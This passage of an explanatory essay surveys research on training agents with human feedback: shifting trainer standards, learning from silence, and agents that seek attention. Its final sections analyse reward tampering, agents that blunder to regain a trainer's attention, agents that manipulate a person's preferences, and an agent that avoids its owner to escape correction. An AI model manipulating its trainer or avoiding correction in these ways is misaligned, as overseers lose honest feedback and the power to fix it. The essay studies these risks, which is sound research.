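| What the agent usually does | V(s) | Feedback on the worst action | Feedback on the middle action | Feedback on the best action |
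|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action is always worth 5, but it receives close to +5 when the agent almost always takes the worst action and close to −5 when the agent almost always takes the best one. The change between these is gradual. If the agent takes the worst action 70% of the time and the best one 30% of the time, V(s) is 3 and the middle action receives +2. If the percentages are reversed, V(s) is 7 and the middle action receives −2.

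Under the same formula, praise shrinks as the agent improves. Suppose the agent takes the best action with probability p and otherwise takes the worst. Then V(s) = 10p, so the feedback on the best action is 10 − 10p. It falls from 10 when the agent never takes the best action to 5 when it does so half the time, 1 at 90%, and 0 when it always does. The feedback on any action approaches 0 as the action's probability approaches 1, because V(s) approaches that action's Q value. Once the agent behaves optimally, the formula gives no positive feedback.

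MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysts teach trainers to do much the same. Trainers learn to reduce praise as the learner adopts an action, to match the size of the feedback to the size of the improvement, and to reward an imperfect step but punish it once the learner can do better. They argue that these habits save the trainer work and always give the learner a direction to improve in. These benefits are a reason for trainers to follow the formula, but not evidence that untrained people do. MacGlashan and colleagues also built a learning rule, COACH, for feedback of this kind.

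To raise their standards exactly in step with the agent's improvement, trainers would have to know its policy. In practice, they have to estimate it from what the agent does. In Ho and colleagues' eight-day experiment, participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of .95 with its true ability. Their ratings of its improvement since the day before were less accurate (.44).

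### Where the model fails

The advantage function correctly predicts that trainers will praise a dog that previously behaved badly and punish one that previously behaved well. Its prediction is wrong for the mediocre dog, which had already taken the same first step twice. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, V(s) equals that action's Q value, so the predicted feedback is zero. Trainers could have given zero by leaving the slider where it was, but their median response was −23.5.

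The model also fails in the opposite direction. The trainers in Ho and colleagues' study knew that their dog had mastered the path, yet after a week of perfect behaviour they still gave about 0.43 for each correct step, where the formula predicts zero. So trainers punished a mediocre habit and rewarded a good one, although the dog was behaving as usual in both cases.

If feedback reflects advantage, it should also average to zero at every level of skill, because V(s) is the average value of the actions the agent takes. Yet Sophie's trainers gave mostly positive rewards, even early in training. A few severe punishments could offset many small rewards, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a standard that always matches the agent's own average.

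There are other ways to model a standard. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, define three forms of feedback:

- Reward feedback equals the immediate reward for the action in the task. Here the standard is the zero point of the task's own scale, and it never moves.
- Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches what the trainer wants in that state, and 0 otherwise. The standard is the trainer's target, which doesn't move either. A trainer who punishes mistakes would give −1 instead of 0.
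- Advantage feedback is A(s,a), and its standard moves with the agent.

We can use the middle action from the earlier example to compare them with the dog experiment. Suppose that the trainer punishes mistakes and that the run ends after this action, so its immediate reward is also 5.

| Earlier behaviour | Reward feedback | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback | Median in the dog experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
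| Worst action | +5 | −1 | +5 | +24 |
| Middle action | +5 | −1 | 0 | −23.5 |
| Best action | +5 | −1 | −5 | −18 |

None of the three forms of feedback explains why trainers would praise a wrong step by a bad dog but punish one by a mediocre or good dog. Policy feedback explains the punishment but not the praise.

One possible repair is to set the standard between the agent's usual behaviour and the trainer's target. If the target is worth 10, the standard could be (1 − w)V(s) + 10w, where w is between 0 and 1. The feedback on the middle action is then 5 − 10w after the worst behaviour, −5w after middling behaviour and −5 after the best. For any w between 0 and 0.5, the signs match the experiment. The weight w might reflect how much progress the trainer expects by now, which could be more if the trainer has already scolded the dog twice for the same detour.

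This repair fits three results by adjusting one number after the fact, so it needs a new test. It still predicts that trainers will give no feedback on behavior the agent always gets right, so it doesn't explain why the trainers in Ho and colleagues' study kept praising their dog.

### Reward as a message

Ho and colleagues ask what trainers think a reward does. Trainers might see it as reinforcement, something the learner wants and will act to get more of, or as communication, a sign that the learner has done what the trainer had in mind. A child who gets candy for using the toilet could conclude that the toilet is a good source of candy, or that using it was the right thing to do.

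A learner that maximizes reward and one that treats feedback as comments on its actions often end up behaving the same way. They behave differently when the feedback contains a positive reward cycle, a loop that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain. In the garden task, the dog can go up, up, right, down, down and left. A trainer who rewards every correct step and punishes every mistake will reward the three steps along the path, punish the two steps into and through the garden, and reward the last step out of it, giving four rewards and two punishments. The learner that maximizes reward will keep repeating this loop and never enter the house, while the one that treats feedback as comments will learn the route.

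Ho and colleagues first asked 39 people to judge 24 single steps, each taken by a different dog. Their feedback for the loop added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 created at least one positive cycle. Another 80 people used a scale with either only physical labels, such as shocks and biscuits, or only spoken ones, such as scolding and praise. The type of label made almost no difference, as 36 of 40 people in one group and 35 of 40 in the other created at least one positive cycle.

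In three further experiments, each with 180 people, the learners responded to the feedback. Some maximised reward, and others used the feedback to infer which route the trainer wanted. People taught the whole task to the learners that inferred the route, but had much less success with the reward maximisers, which learned to stay on the path and then often walked back and forth collecting praise. Simulated teachers succeeded with every type of learner by giving a large reward only for reaching the house, so the reward maximisers were able to learn the task.

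The trainers could see the reward maximisers failing to go in, and had ten game days to react. Giving less praise for steps along the path would have helped, but the trainers didn't reduce it more for the reward maximisers than for the other learners. Trainers don't always adapt to a learner, even when their approach clearly isn't working.

In these experiments, the day-to-day change in rewards for correct path steps did not differ detectably between learners that usually mastered the task and learners that usually didn't. We might expect a difference if rewards shrank because of a learner's overall progress. But all the learners learned to stay on the path, so trainers may have seen similar progress on those steps.

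I think Ho and colleagues show convincingly that people don't design their feedback for a learner that plans ahead to maximise it. It is less clear that people are communicating instead. Ho points out in *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* that a reward maximiser that ignores future feedback behaves identically to a learner that treats feedback as communication. Someone who means to reinforce but assumes the dog is short-sighted would create the same cycles. Chuang and colleagues found that people had more success with myopic Q-learners, which fits this explanation.

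People may also intend to reinforce but give rewards and punishments badly. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake. In the single-step experiment, only 15 of the 39 people clearly rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction, which Ho and colleagues had not predicted from either account.

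In the basic communication account, the trainer judges every action against a fixed target, so a detour should never earn praise. Ho and colleagues suggest that feedback could also depend on how competent the trainer thinks the learner is. They cite earlier research in which people who believed a teacher knew their ability took praise badly and criticism well, presumably because praise implied low expectations and criticism implied high ones.

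With this addition, communication explains the dog experiment rather well. By praising a bad dog for a detour, the trainer tells it that it is getting closer to the right behavior. By scolding a mediocre dog for the same detour, the trainer tells it that a better route exists, which silence would not convey. Continued praise for a perfect dog could mean "keep doing that", since a dog used to praise might take silence as a correction. But a trainer could have some message in mind for almost any pattern of feedback, so to test this account against the advantage model, researchers would need to specify beforehand which message a trainer will choose and how the learner is supposed to interpret it.

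### Raising the standard on purpose

Animal trainers deliberately raise their standards when they shape behaviour. In Skinner's explanation, included in an online summary from the technical university EPFL, the trainer first feeds a bird for turning slightly towards a chosen spot. Once the bird turns that way more often, the trainer withholds food until it also moves slightly towards the spot, and then keeps raising the requirement. Peterson's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping* traces the method to a day during the Second World War when Skinner and his students tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. Skinner worked the feeder by hand, rewarding the bird first for looking at the ball, then for touching it, and then for pecking it.

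The standard in shaping, like the mixed standard above, depends on both the learner's current behaviour and a final target. The bird gets food for glancing at the ball because glancing leads towards bowling, but only until it can do better. Skinner raised the standard by withholding food, which corresponds to zero on the slider, whereas the dog's trainers punished a step that was no longer good enough.

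Skinner judged by eye when to ask for more. A percentile schedule calculates this instead, rewarding a performance only if it beats a chosen share of the learner's recent ones. Suppose a pupil's last five spells of work lasted 20, 30, 35, 50 and 60 seconds, and the teacher rewards only spells longer than the middle one, 35 seconds. If the next five spells last 40, 45, 55, 60 and 70 seconds, the requirement rises to more than 55 seconds.

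This rule raises the standard while keeping rewards frequent. About half of the pupil's spells will beat the recent median at any level of skill, provided that performance varies and doesn't decline. Under the advantage model, in contrast, praise disappears as the pupil settles into the best behaviour. For learners who need frequent rewards, *K-Schedules Meet Precision Measurement* recommends a schedule that adjusts to their current behaviour. It warns that common systems in precision teaching, which trains learners to perform a skill at an increasing rate, reward them too rarely. One such system requires learners to beat their personal best.

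A trainer also has to decide how many past performances to consider when setting a requirement. In *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin varied this number for four students. If the requirement depends on only the last few performances, one bad day will lower it, whereas a requirement based on a long record will rise slowly even when the learner is making real progress. Human trainers presumably also differ in how far back they look, but we can't tell from the dog experiment, because both earlier runs were identical and agreed with the label people had heard.

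## How an agent can allow for a trainer who changes

An agent receives the trainer's feedback but can't see the trainer state behind it. Every learning rule therefore assumes something about that state, even if its designers never say so. TAMER, for example, assumes that the same action will keep getting about the same feedback. This assumption fails when trainers praise less, raise their standards or look away. Some designs only interpret feedback in light of what the trainer is probably doing. Others also change the trainer state, for instance by calling back a trainer who has looked away.

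### What silence means

TAMER ignores silence, because the trainer may be satisfied, distracted or out of the room. Other learners treat it as a reward of zero, so a long silence gradually erases what earlier praise taught them. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) argue that silence is often informative, but that its meaning depends on the trainer's habits.

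In their model, the trainer first judges whether an action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. After an action that seems correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise gives a reward. After one that seems incorrect, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes. So

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

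Two hypothetical trainers, Ruth and Paul, each misjudge 5% of actions. Ruth mostly rewards, so she is silent after 10% of the actions she thinks correct and 90% of those she thinks incorrect. Paul mostly punishes, so his percentages are reversed. The agent tries an action that has a 50% chance of being correct, and gets no response.

| | Ruth (mostly rewards) | Paul (mostly punishes) |
|---|---|---|
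| Chance of silence if the action is correct | 14% | 86% |
| Chance of silence if it is incorrect | 86% | 14% |
| Chance that it was correct, given silence | 14% | 86% |

If the agent thinks Ruth and Paul are equally likely to be its trainer, it learns nothing about the action from the silence. But it can learn who is training it from the response to an action it already knows is correct. If the trainer is silent after such an action, the agent should be 86% confident that the trainer is Paul, because Paul would be silent 86% of the time and Ruth 14%. If the trainer is then silent after an unfamiliar action, the chance that the action was correct rises from 50% to 76% (0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14).

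The algorithm I-SABL does this for a continuous range of habits. A simpler version, SABL, uses fixed values of μ⁺ and μ⁻. Loftin and colleagues, who developed both algorithms, tested them with people who trained an animated dog to chase rats from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points, and the dog ran up, down, left or right.

Trainers responded to most correct actions but few incorrect ones in 125 cases, to most of both in 93, mostly to incorrect ones in six, and to few of either in three. The paper calls these cases participants, but they total 227 and only 169 people took part, so they are probably training sessions.

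The mix of habits depends a lot on who the trainers are. Loftin and colleagues had recruited partly through dog-training groups, and rewarding without punishing is a common approach to training dogs. *Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, describes a further study with 211 online workers. They responded to most actions, both correct and incorrect, in 446 of the 519 sessions analysed, and mostly rewarded in only 59. Whether the agent looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference.

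With human trainers, SABL learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a learner that ignored silence, like TAMER, and 19% for one that counted silence as zero reward. SABL's lead may have little to do with how it treated silence, though. In simulations of the same kind of task, Loftin and colleagues set SABL's μ⁺ and μ⁻ to the same value, which makes silence equally likely after correct and incorrect actions. If they used that setting with people too, the lead came from how SABL handled key presses.

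The comparison between I-SABL and SABL is a better test of whether learning from silence helps. In a second study, in which only 26 people completed a session, I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Both took about equally long to get 75% of the task right, and I-SABL did better after that, which makes sense because it needs some known answers before it can identify the trainer's habits.

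Loftin and colleagues also used simulated trainers to measure what happens when the agent is wrong about the trainer's habits. The agent had to identify one of 192 tasks on a grid, and the table shows the average number of steps it needed. "Failed" means it didn't learn the task in most runs.

| What the trainer does | Agent infers habits | Agent assumes both | Agent assumes mostly rewards | Agent assumes mostly punishments |
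|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | Failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence costs time, but reading it backwards can prevent learning altogether. Inferring the habits costs little compared with knowing them from the start.

For *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 people to judge recorded games of Pac-Man. The people were silent about 30% of the time, and agents learned better when the program counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the recorded moves were better than random ones, and an agent trained with every move labeled "good" did better than one trained with every move labeled "bad", so some of the benefit would appear even if silence meant nothing.

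I-SABL assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same, but in Loftin and colleagues' first study, trainers changed their habits in about 15% of sessions. In ten of the 64 sessions that began with mostly rewards, the trainer started punishing mistakes as well, often when the agent had improved, and from then on silence no longer indicated a mistake.

A trainer who stops responding once satisfied causes more trouble. Suppose Ruth rewards a correct action once, which raises the odds that it is correct from even to 19 to 1. She then stops responding because she thinks the dog has learned it. If the agent still expects her usual rewards, each silence counts against the action by about 6 to 1. After two silences, the odds are about 2 to 1 that the action is wrong. I-SABL only reads the trainer state, which here would be out of date.

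### When praise gets smaller

An agent that ignores silence can still unlearn good behaviour if the trainer's praise gets weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder.

The trainer first showed the robot the ball and gave it many quick rewards for staying still, which TAMER added up into a large signal. The trainer then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

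TAMER treats each signal as a measurement of how much feedback the action deserves, so a small reward meant as approval can count against an action. Suppose it predicts 3.2 for staying still and 3.0 for driving forward, with a step size of 0.1. If the trainer approves of staying still and gives a reward of 1, the prediction for staying still drops to 2.98 because the reward is below 3.2, and driving forward becomes the greedy action.

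MacGlashan and colleagues designed the learning rule COACH for policy-dependent feedback. It uses a feedback signal f to change the parameters θ behind the agent's action probabilities π by Δθ = α f ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a), where α is the step size. The action becomes more likely if f is positive and less likely if f is negative. A smaller reward therefore strengthens the action less but never weakens it, and the parameters stay the same when the trainer gives no feedback.

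COACH also works when the trainer's standard changes. Its update rule is correct on average if the feedback equals Q(s,a) − v(s), where v(s), the trainer's standard, can be any quantity that doesn't depend on the action. Raising v(s) lowers the feedback on every action in that state by the same amount. Since the action probabilities must add up to 1, the resulting changes to the update cancel out on average.

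Trainers don't have to follow the advantage function exactly. A standard partway between the agent's usual behaviour and the trainer's target would also work, as long as the trainer applies it equally to every action in a state. Over a short session, changes in the standard may not cancel out, and a trainer who has just become stricter could temporarily discourage the best action.

COACH learned all five behaviours that the researchers tried to teach the TurtleBot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately praised the robot less as it improved, and the team designed the example with the ball and cylinder to show the problem. Unlearning can therefore happen, but we don't know how often it would with ordinary trainers.

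COACH uses feedback in a way that makes the trainer's current standard matter less, without estimating the trainer's state or trying to change it.

### Comparisons and corrections

Bahrpeyma concludes from this work that any signal that depends on the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. A learner can allow for this by comparing the trainer's signals with one another instead of interpreting each one on its own.

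In Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen convert a person's scores into comparisons. They take ten consecutive clips of behaviour, which cover five seconds, and assume the person's standard barely changes in that time. They compare the scores for all 45 pairs of clips, treating a difference of less than 5% of the scale as a tie, and train a reward model on the results.

In an invented example, a person training an agent on a search task at first gives wandering +0.6 and heading straight for the target +0.9. Later, the same person expects more and gives them −0.5 and +0.1. If a model is trained on the raw scores, the early wandering counts as better than heading straight for the target later. Within each five-second window, though, heading straight for the target scores higher, so comparing scores only within a window ranks the two behaviours consistently.

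Ji and Chen report that Pref-GUIDE trained significantly better agents than methods using raw scores. A version that combined the models of many people even beat rewards designed by experts. Some of that gain could come from averaging out individual mistakes, whether or not anyone's standard changed. The feedback came from existing recordings, so Pref-GUIDE could read the trainer state but not change it. Five seconds may also be too short to show whether a search strategy is good.

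Standards can drift over much longer periods. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined verdicts on Chatbot Arena, a platform where people judge the answers of AI chatbots. People judged unchanged models steadily more harshly from 2023 to 2024, and individual raters became harsher too. The drift affected people's absolute judgements of all the models, but not how they ranked them relative to each other. The researchers could therefore remove it by comparing each model with unchanged reference models that people had judged in the same period.

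An agent in interactive shaping could use this method by occasionally replaying an old clip of its behaviour for the trainer to score again. If the clip earned +0.6 last week and +0.2 today, the trainer's standard has probably risen by about 0.4, and the agent could correct for that. The agent would have to label the clip as a replay. Otherwise the trainer might think the agent had got worse, which would change the trainer state that the replay was meant to measure.

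Trainers can also say how to improve an action instead of scoring it. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses corrections such as "more to the left". A neural network learns to predict the correction for each state and action. The program adjusts the agent's planned action by the predicted correction, predicts a new correction for the result, and repeats this until the action barely changes.

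They tested this on simulated billiards and on a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the training needed by about a third, and it took five times as many labels to get the same reduction with ordinary scores. In the robot task, it took almost ten times as many scores to match the corrections. A program supplied the corrections in nearly all of these tests, and a person supplied them only in a final trial with a real robot.

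A correction should depend less on the trainer's mood or expectations than a score does, since "more to the left" is right or wrong whatever the trainer thinks of the agent. The trainer's standards still affect when the corrections stop, because a lenient trainer will accept a shot that a stricter one would keep adjusting. The method can also adapt a trained agent to new preferences, but someone has to notice that the preferences have changed and supply new corrections.

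### Paying attention to the trainer's attention

A robot that learns at home will often have nobody watching it. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz designed a robot that allows for this. When a person is watching, it chooses with equal probability between an action the person hasn't seen it take in that state and one the person has approved. When nobody is watching, it takes only approved actions if it has any, which should reduce the damage it does while unsupervised.

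In a simulation, the robot had to push a cup to the edge of a table without knocking it off. When the trainer watched only 20 of the 100 attempts, this robot collected 44% more reward than one that did not account for whether the trainer was watching. The advantage fell to 26% when the trainer watched half the attempts, and to 6% when the trainer watched all of them.

An experiment with ten people and a real robot found no significant difference during the session (p = .787) or after the researchers continued each robot's training in simulation (p = .085). The researchers scheduled when people would pay attention and sent them behind a curtain the rest of the time, so the robot never had to infer whether anyone was watching.

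The design probably changes the trainer state, though it is meant only to read it. The trainer sees the robot's experiments but not the periods when it sticks to what it knows. A trainer who judges the robot by those experiments will underestimate it, and may keep praising behaviour it has already mastered. The robot also subtracts disapprovals from approvals to decide whether an action is safe. If a lenient trainer approves an action five times, then adopts a higher standard and disapproves of it four times, the robot will still count the action as approved.

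An agent can also make it easier for the trainer to respond by slowing down when it is unsure. Peng and colleagues' virtual dog did this, and it got more feedback per step at those moments. Slowing down may also make silence more informative. The dog's fastest steps took 0.5 seconds, while people took roughly 0.5 to 1.1 seconds to respond in earlier research that Peng and colleagues cite, so silence after a fast step may only mean that the trainer ran out of time.

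A pilot with 45 people compared three ways of setting the dog's speed based on its uncertainty. The dog took the longest to train when it dropped to its slowest speed whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. More people succeeded with a smooth S-shaped curve than with a straight line, so the main experiment used the curve.

An agent that slows down may also change the trainer's state. One person said "I feel less stressful when the dog slows down", and valued the time to decide whether to reward or punish. But Peng and colleagues didn't measure whether people changed their feedback habits during training, and they acknowledge that their learning algorithm, a form of SABL, wouldn't work well if those habits changed.

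In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) let the robot ask its trainer for attention. It asks only if no action in its current state has more approvals than disapprovals, and it must take a minimum number of actions between requests. In a simulated cup-sorting task, it needed attention for about 19 actions, compared with 185 for a robot that asked at regular intervals, and it collected 11% more reward.

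Twelve people then supervised a real robot while copying out a list of words. With the robot that asked for attention, they copied 77.5% more and gave 48.5% less feedback than with the earlier design, and the robot performed no worse. However, the robot had already had some training and took only twelve actions in each round, so there was little time for a difference in performance to emerge.

This robot changes the trainer state on purpose, by drawing the person's attention away from the words. It doesn't have to act badly to do this, unlike the Tetris agent that misbehaved when its trainer went quiet, and its requests give the trainer accurate information about what the robot lacks. The simulation assumes that every request succeeds, whereas a busy person might ignore some or answer carelessly. The rule for asking is also fixed, so the robot can't learn to ask more often just to get more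 approval.

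## Influence, incentive and manipulation told apart

A robot that calls its trainer back from another task changes the person who judges it. Researchers hoped that a Tetris agent would do the same by playing badly when its trainer went quiet, and Knox and colleagues write that their misbehaving agents "affected their feedback source". It is a short step from there to the claim that shaping agents were early cases of machines influencing their own reward. That claim runs together three questions:

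- Does the agent's behaviour change the trainer?
- Does the agent's objective favour changing the trainer?
- Is the change manipulative?

A kitchen timer influences what a cook does, but it has no incentive to, because it has no objective that improves when the cook gets up. A good teacher influences pupils on purpose, and few people would call that manipulation.

### Four premises

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define an instrumental goal in two parts. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event, and if the event increases the reward it observes. For an agent that learns from a trainer, the argument for such a goal needs four premises:

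1. The agent's reward depends on the trainer state.
2. The agent's actions change the trainer state.
3. The agent's objective counts the reward it receives after the change.
4. The agent can learn or plan for the effect.

If all four premises hold, the agent can come to favour an action because of its effect on the trainer. The fourth did not hold for Sophie. Her gaze followed a fixed routine, so she couldn't have learned to glance around more often even if every glance had earned her a reward. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, applies a similar rule to personal AI agents: a bonus or a budget counts as an incentive only if it affects the agent's decisions, regardless of what it is called in the prompt.

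The premises still don't guarantee that a system benefits from influencing people, because the drawbacks may outweigh the gains. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that a system with little power over people will often have no incentive to change them, while a system that can influence them easily often will. Everitt and colleagues make a related point about their causal diagrams, which use arrows to show what can affect what. If no path runs from the agent's actions through the trainer to the reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence the trainer. If a path exists, the agent may have such a goal, but the diagram alone can't establish that it does.

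Here is how the main agents in this research fare on the four premises:

| Agent | Feedback depends on trainer state | Agent's behaviour or display changes that state | Objective counts later feedback | Agent can learn or plan for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris agent with a graph beside it | Yes | Yes, through the graph | No | No |
| Tetris agent that misbehaves when ignored | Yes | Uncertain | No | No |
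| Sophie with gaze | Yes | Probably, though her pauses may explain it | Yes | Not for gaze |
| Virtual dog that slows down when unsure | Yes | Probably, though the extra time may explain it | No | No |
| Scripted dog that repeats a detour | Yes | Yes, with help from labels | It has no objective | No |
| Reward-maximising dogs in the garden task | Probably | Not detectably | Yes | Only to collect praise |
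| Robot that asks for attention | Yes | Probably, by asking | No | No |

No agent meets all four premises. The two Tetris agents do not meet the third because both use TAMER, which is myopic. Researchers also wrote the rules for the gaze, the graphs, the misbehaviour and the requests for attention, and none of the learning algorithms could adjust those rules. These experiments therefore give some evidence of influence, stronger for the graphs than for the misbehaviour, but no evidence of a learned incentive.

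Sophie comes closer to manipulation than the TAMER agents because Q-learning counts later reward. She might have learned to favour a cooking step that made her trainer more generous with later rewards, but nobody looked for this. Researchers did test her gaze, but Q-learning could not control it.

The reward-maximising dogs learned from live trainers, and many ended up pacing back and forth for praise. They exploited a habit their trainers already had, though they are the example most easily mistaken for manipulation. Everitt and colleagues make a similar distinction when they reserve "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and exclude agents that merely find a loophole in it.

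Researchers could test directly for a learned incentive by giving an agent an objective that includes later feedback, letting it observe whether the trainer is watching, and leaving it free to choose bad moves. A second agent would learn from a simulated trainer whose attention came and went on a fixed schedule. If only the first agent started making mistakes to regain attention, it would have learned to do so from how its mistakes affected the trainer.

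### When a blunder pays

Suppose an inattentive trainer gives a reward of 0 for every ordinary move. A blunder earns the agent −1, but it makes the trainer watch the next three moves, each of which earns 1.

A myopic agent compares −1 for the blunder with 0 for an ordinary move, and never blunders. Now let the agent multiply a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The blunder is then worth

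−1 + γ + γ² + γ³

An ordinary move is worth 0 because the trainer stays inattentive. The blunder is worth more if γ + γ² + γ³ exceeds 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.544.

| Discount factor γ | Value of the blunder |
|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 0.544 | About 0 |
| 0.75 | +0.73 |
| 0.9 | +1.44 |

The threshold stays the same if the trainer stops watching again after three moves and the agent can repeat the blunder, because every round of four moves is worth the same as the first, apart from discounting. The threshold does depend on how long the trainer's attention lasts. If it lasts two moves, γ must exceed about 0.618, and if it lasts only one, the blunder is never worthwhile. Even if the trainer kept watching forever, γ would have to exceed 0.5.

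Sophie's discount factor was 0.75, so an agent with her objective would gain from blundering in this example, but it would still have to discover this. Sophie's state described the kitchen but not the trainer, so a learner like her couldn't tell whether anyone was watching. It would sometimes blunder in front of an attentive trainer and lose the reward for a good move. It would also have to blunder often enough within one session to notice that praise tended to follow.

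In the example, the incentive depends on the discount factor, which a programmer chooses, often for unrelated reasons. A higher discount factor helps an agent learn a long recipe, but it also gives more weight to the trainer's future attention.

### Reward functions that change with the person

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues give a general model of this situation. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a single reward function R. Their Dynamic Reward MDP replaces that function with a family of them:

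⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Each θ in Θ is a cognitive state of the person, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the system, such as preferences, beliefs or emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a will change both the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. In interactive shaping, θ is the trainer state z.

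By design, the model does not specify which version of the person should judge each step. Carroll and colleagues show why the choice matters with an invented user named Bob. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone by an AI system at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more conspiracy theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

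Over three steps, the totals are:

| Who judges each step | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him, because the two later rewards of 100 outweigh the initial −100. If it counted only the first two steps, it would leave him alone, because that would earn a total of 20, while converting him would earn 0.

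Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble some of these choices. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning usually maximise total clicks or similar signals, and each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. These systems therefore resemble the first row, and may score higher by changing what users like. Methods that learn a model of someone's judgements and then use it to train a system can resemble the second row, and some methods for language models resemble the third.

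They also prove a more general result for a person with two cognitive states, where the system can move the person from the first state to the second but nothing can move them back. A system that adds up the person's reactions as they come will favour the change if it looks far enough ahead and can earn a higher average reward after the change than is possible without it. The theorem does not cover lapses of attention like the one in the blunder example, because the trainer returns to the earlier state.

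An objective of this kind can even favour a change that neither version of the person wants. One of their examples can be adapted to a trainer who gives 5 for good work and 0 for clowning when in an ordinary mood, but 25 and 20 when amused. Clowning makes the trainer amused for the next step, and good work restores the ordinary mood. The trainer prefers good work in both moods, but an agent that maximises total feedback will clown at every step except the last.

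The evidence about existing systems comes from analysing their objectives, not from measuring what the systems do. Carroll and colleagues say that their examples are simple and that matching each method to an objective requires further assumptions. Their match for TAMER looks wrong. They list it among the methods that add up reward over time, but Knox and colleagues describe it as maximising only immediate reward. TAMER takes each signal from the trainer's current state but doesn't add later signals to the total, so it belongs with the myopic objectives that Carroll and colleagues list separately.

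Their definitions of influence and incentive are also broader than the four premises. A system influences a person, in their sense, if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. An incentive for influence exists if every policy that is best for the objective influences the person, even as a side effect.

By this standard, a myopic Tetris agent could have an incentive for influence merely because good play satisfies the trainer, who then stops pressing keys. This makes the claim about shaping agents easy to defend, but the claim no longer implies that the agent gains anything from the trainer's reaction. Doing nothing also has no clear meaning in Tetris, since a falling piece has to land somewhere, so the experiments instead used an ordinary agent for comparison, such as one that always makes its best move.

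### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues propose a way for an agent to plan ahead without gaining from a change in its own reward. An ordinary agent scores each future state by the reward function that will be in force at that time. A current-reward-function agent predicts the same future states but scores them all by the function in force now. If Θₜ stands for the reward function at time t, an agent deciding at time k replaces the first sum below with the second:

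Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) → Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Suppose a shaping agent uses its current estimate of the trainer's judgements, Ĥ, as its reward function. If Ĥ gives a good move 1 and a blunder −1 whether or not anyone is watching, a blunder scores 2 less than a good move. The trainer's attention after a blunder adds no reward, because good moves score 1 even when unwatched.

Everitt and colleagues show that it matters how an agent plans for possible changes to its reward function. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its owner wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the owner, the owner corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

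- An ordinary agent switches both rewards to +1 and collects everything.
- A current-reward-function agent that takes into account how its future self will behave avoids the owner. If the owner corrected its reward function, its future self would stop collecting rocks, which its present function values.
- A current-reward-function agent that plans as if its present function will always guide it neither avoids the owner nor uses the tiles. It passes the owner, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

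The second agent would be poorly suited to a trainer whose standards rise. It would have a reason to keep the trainer from becoming stricter, since a stricter trainer would redirect its future behaviour. The third agent has no such reason, under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it doesn't directly affect the outside world. A human trainer easily breaks this assumption. For example, Sophie's trainers could change what she did next by clicking on an object, so a change in the trainer could affect the kitchen as well as the reward.

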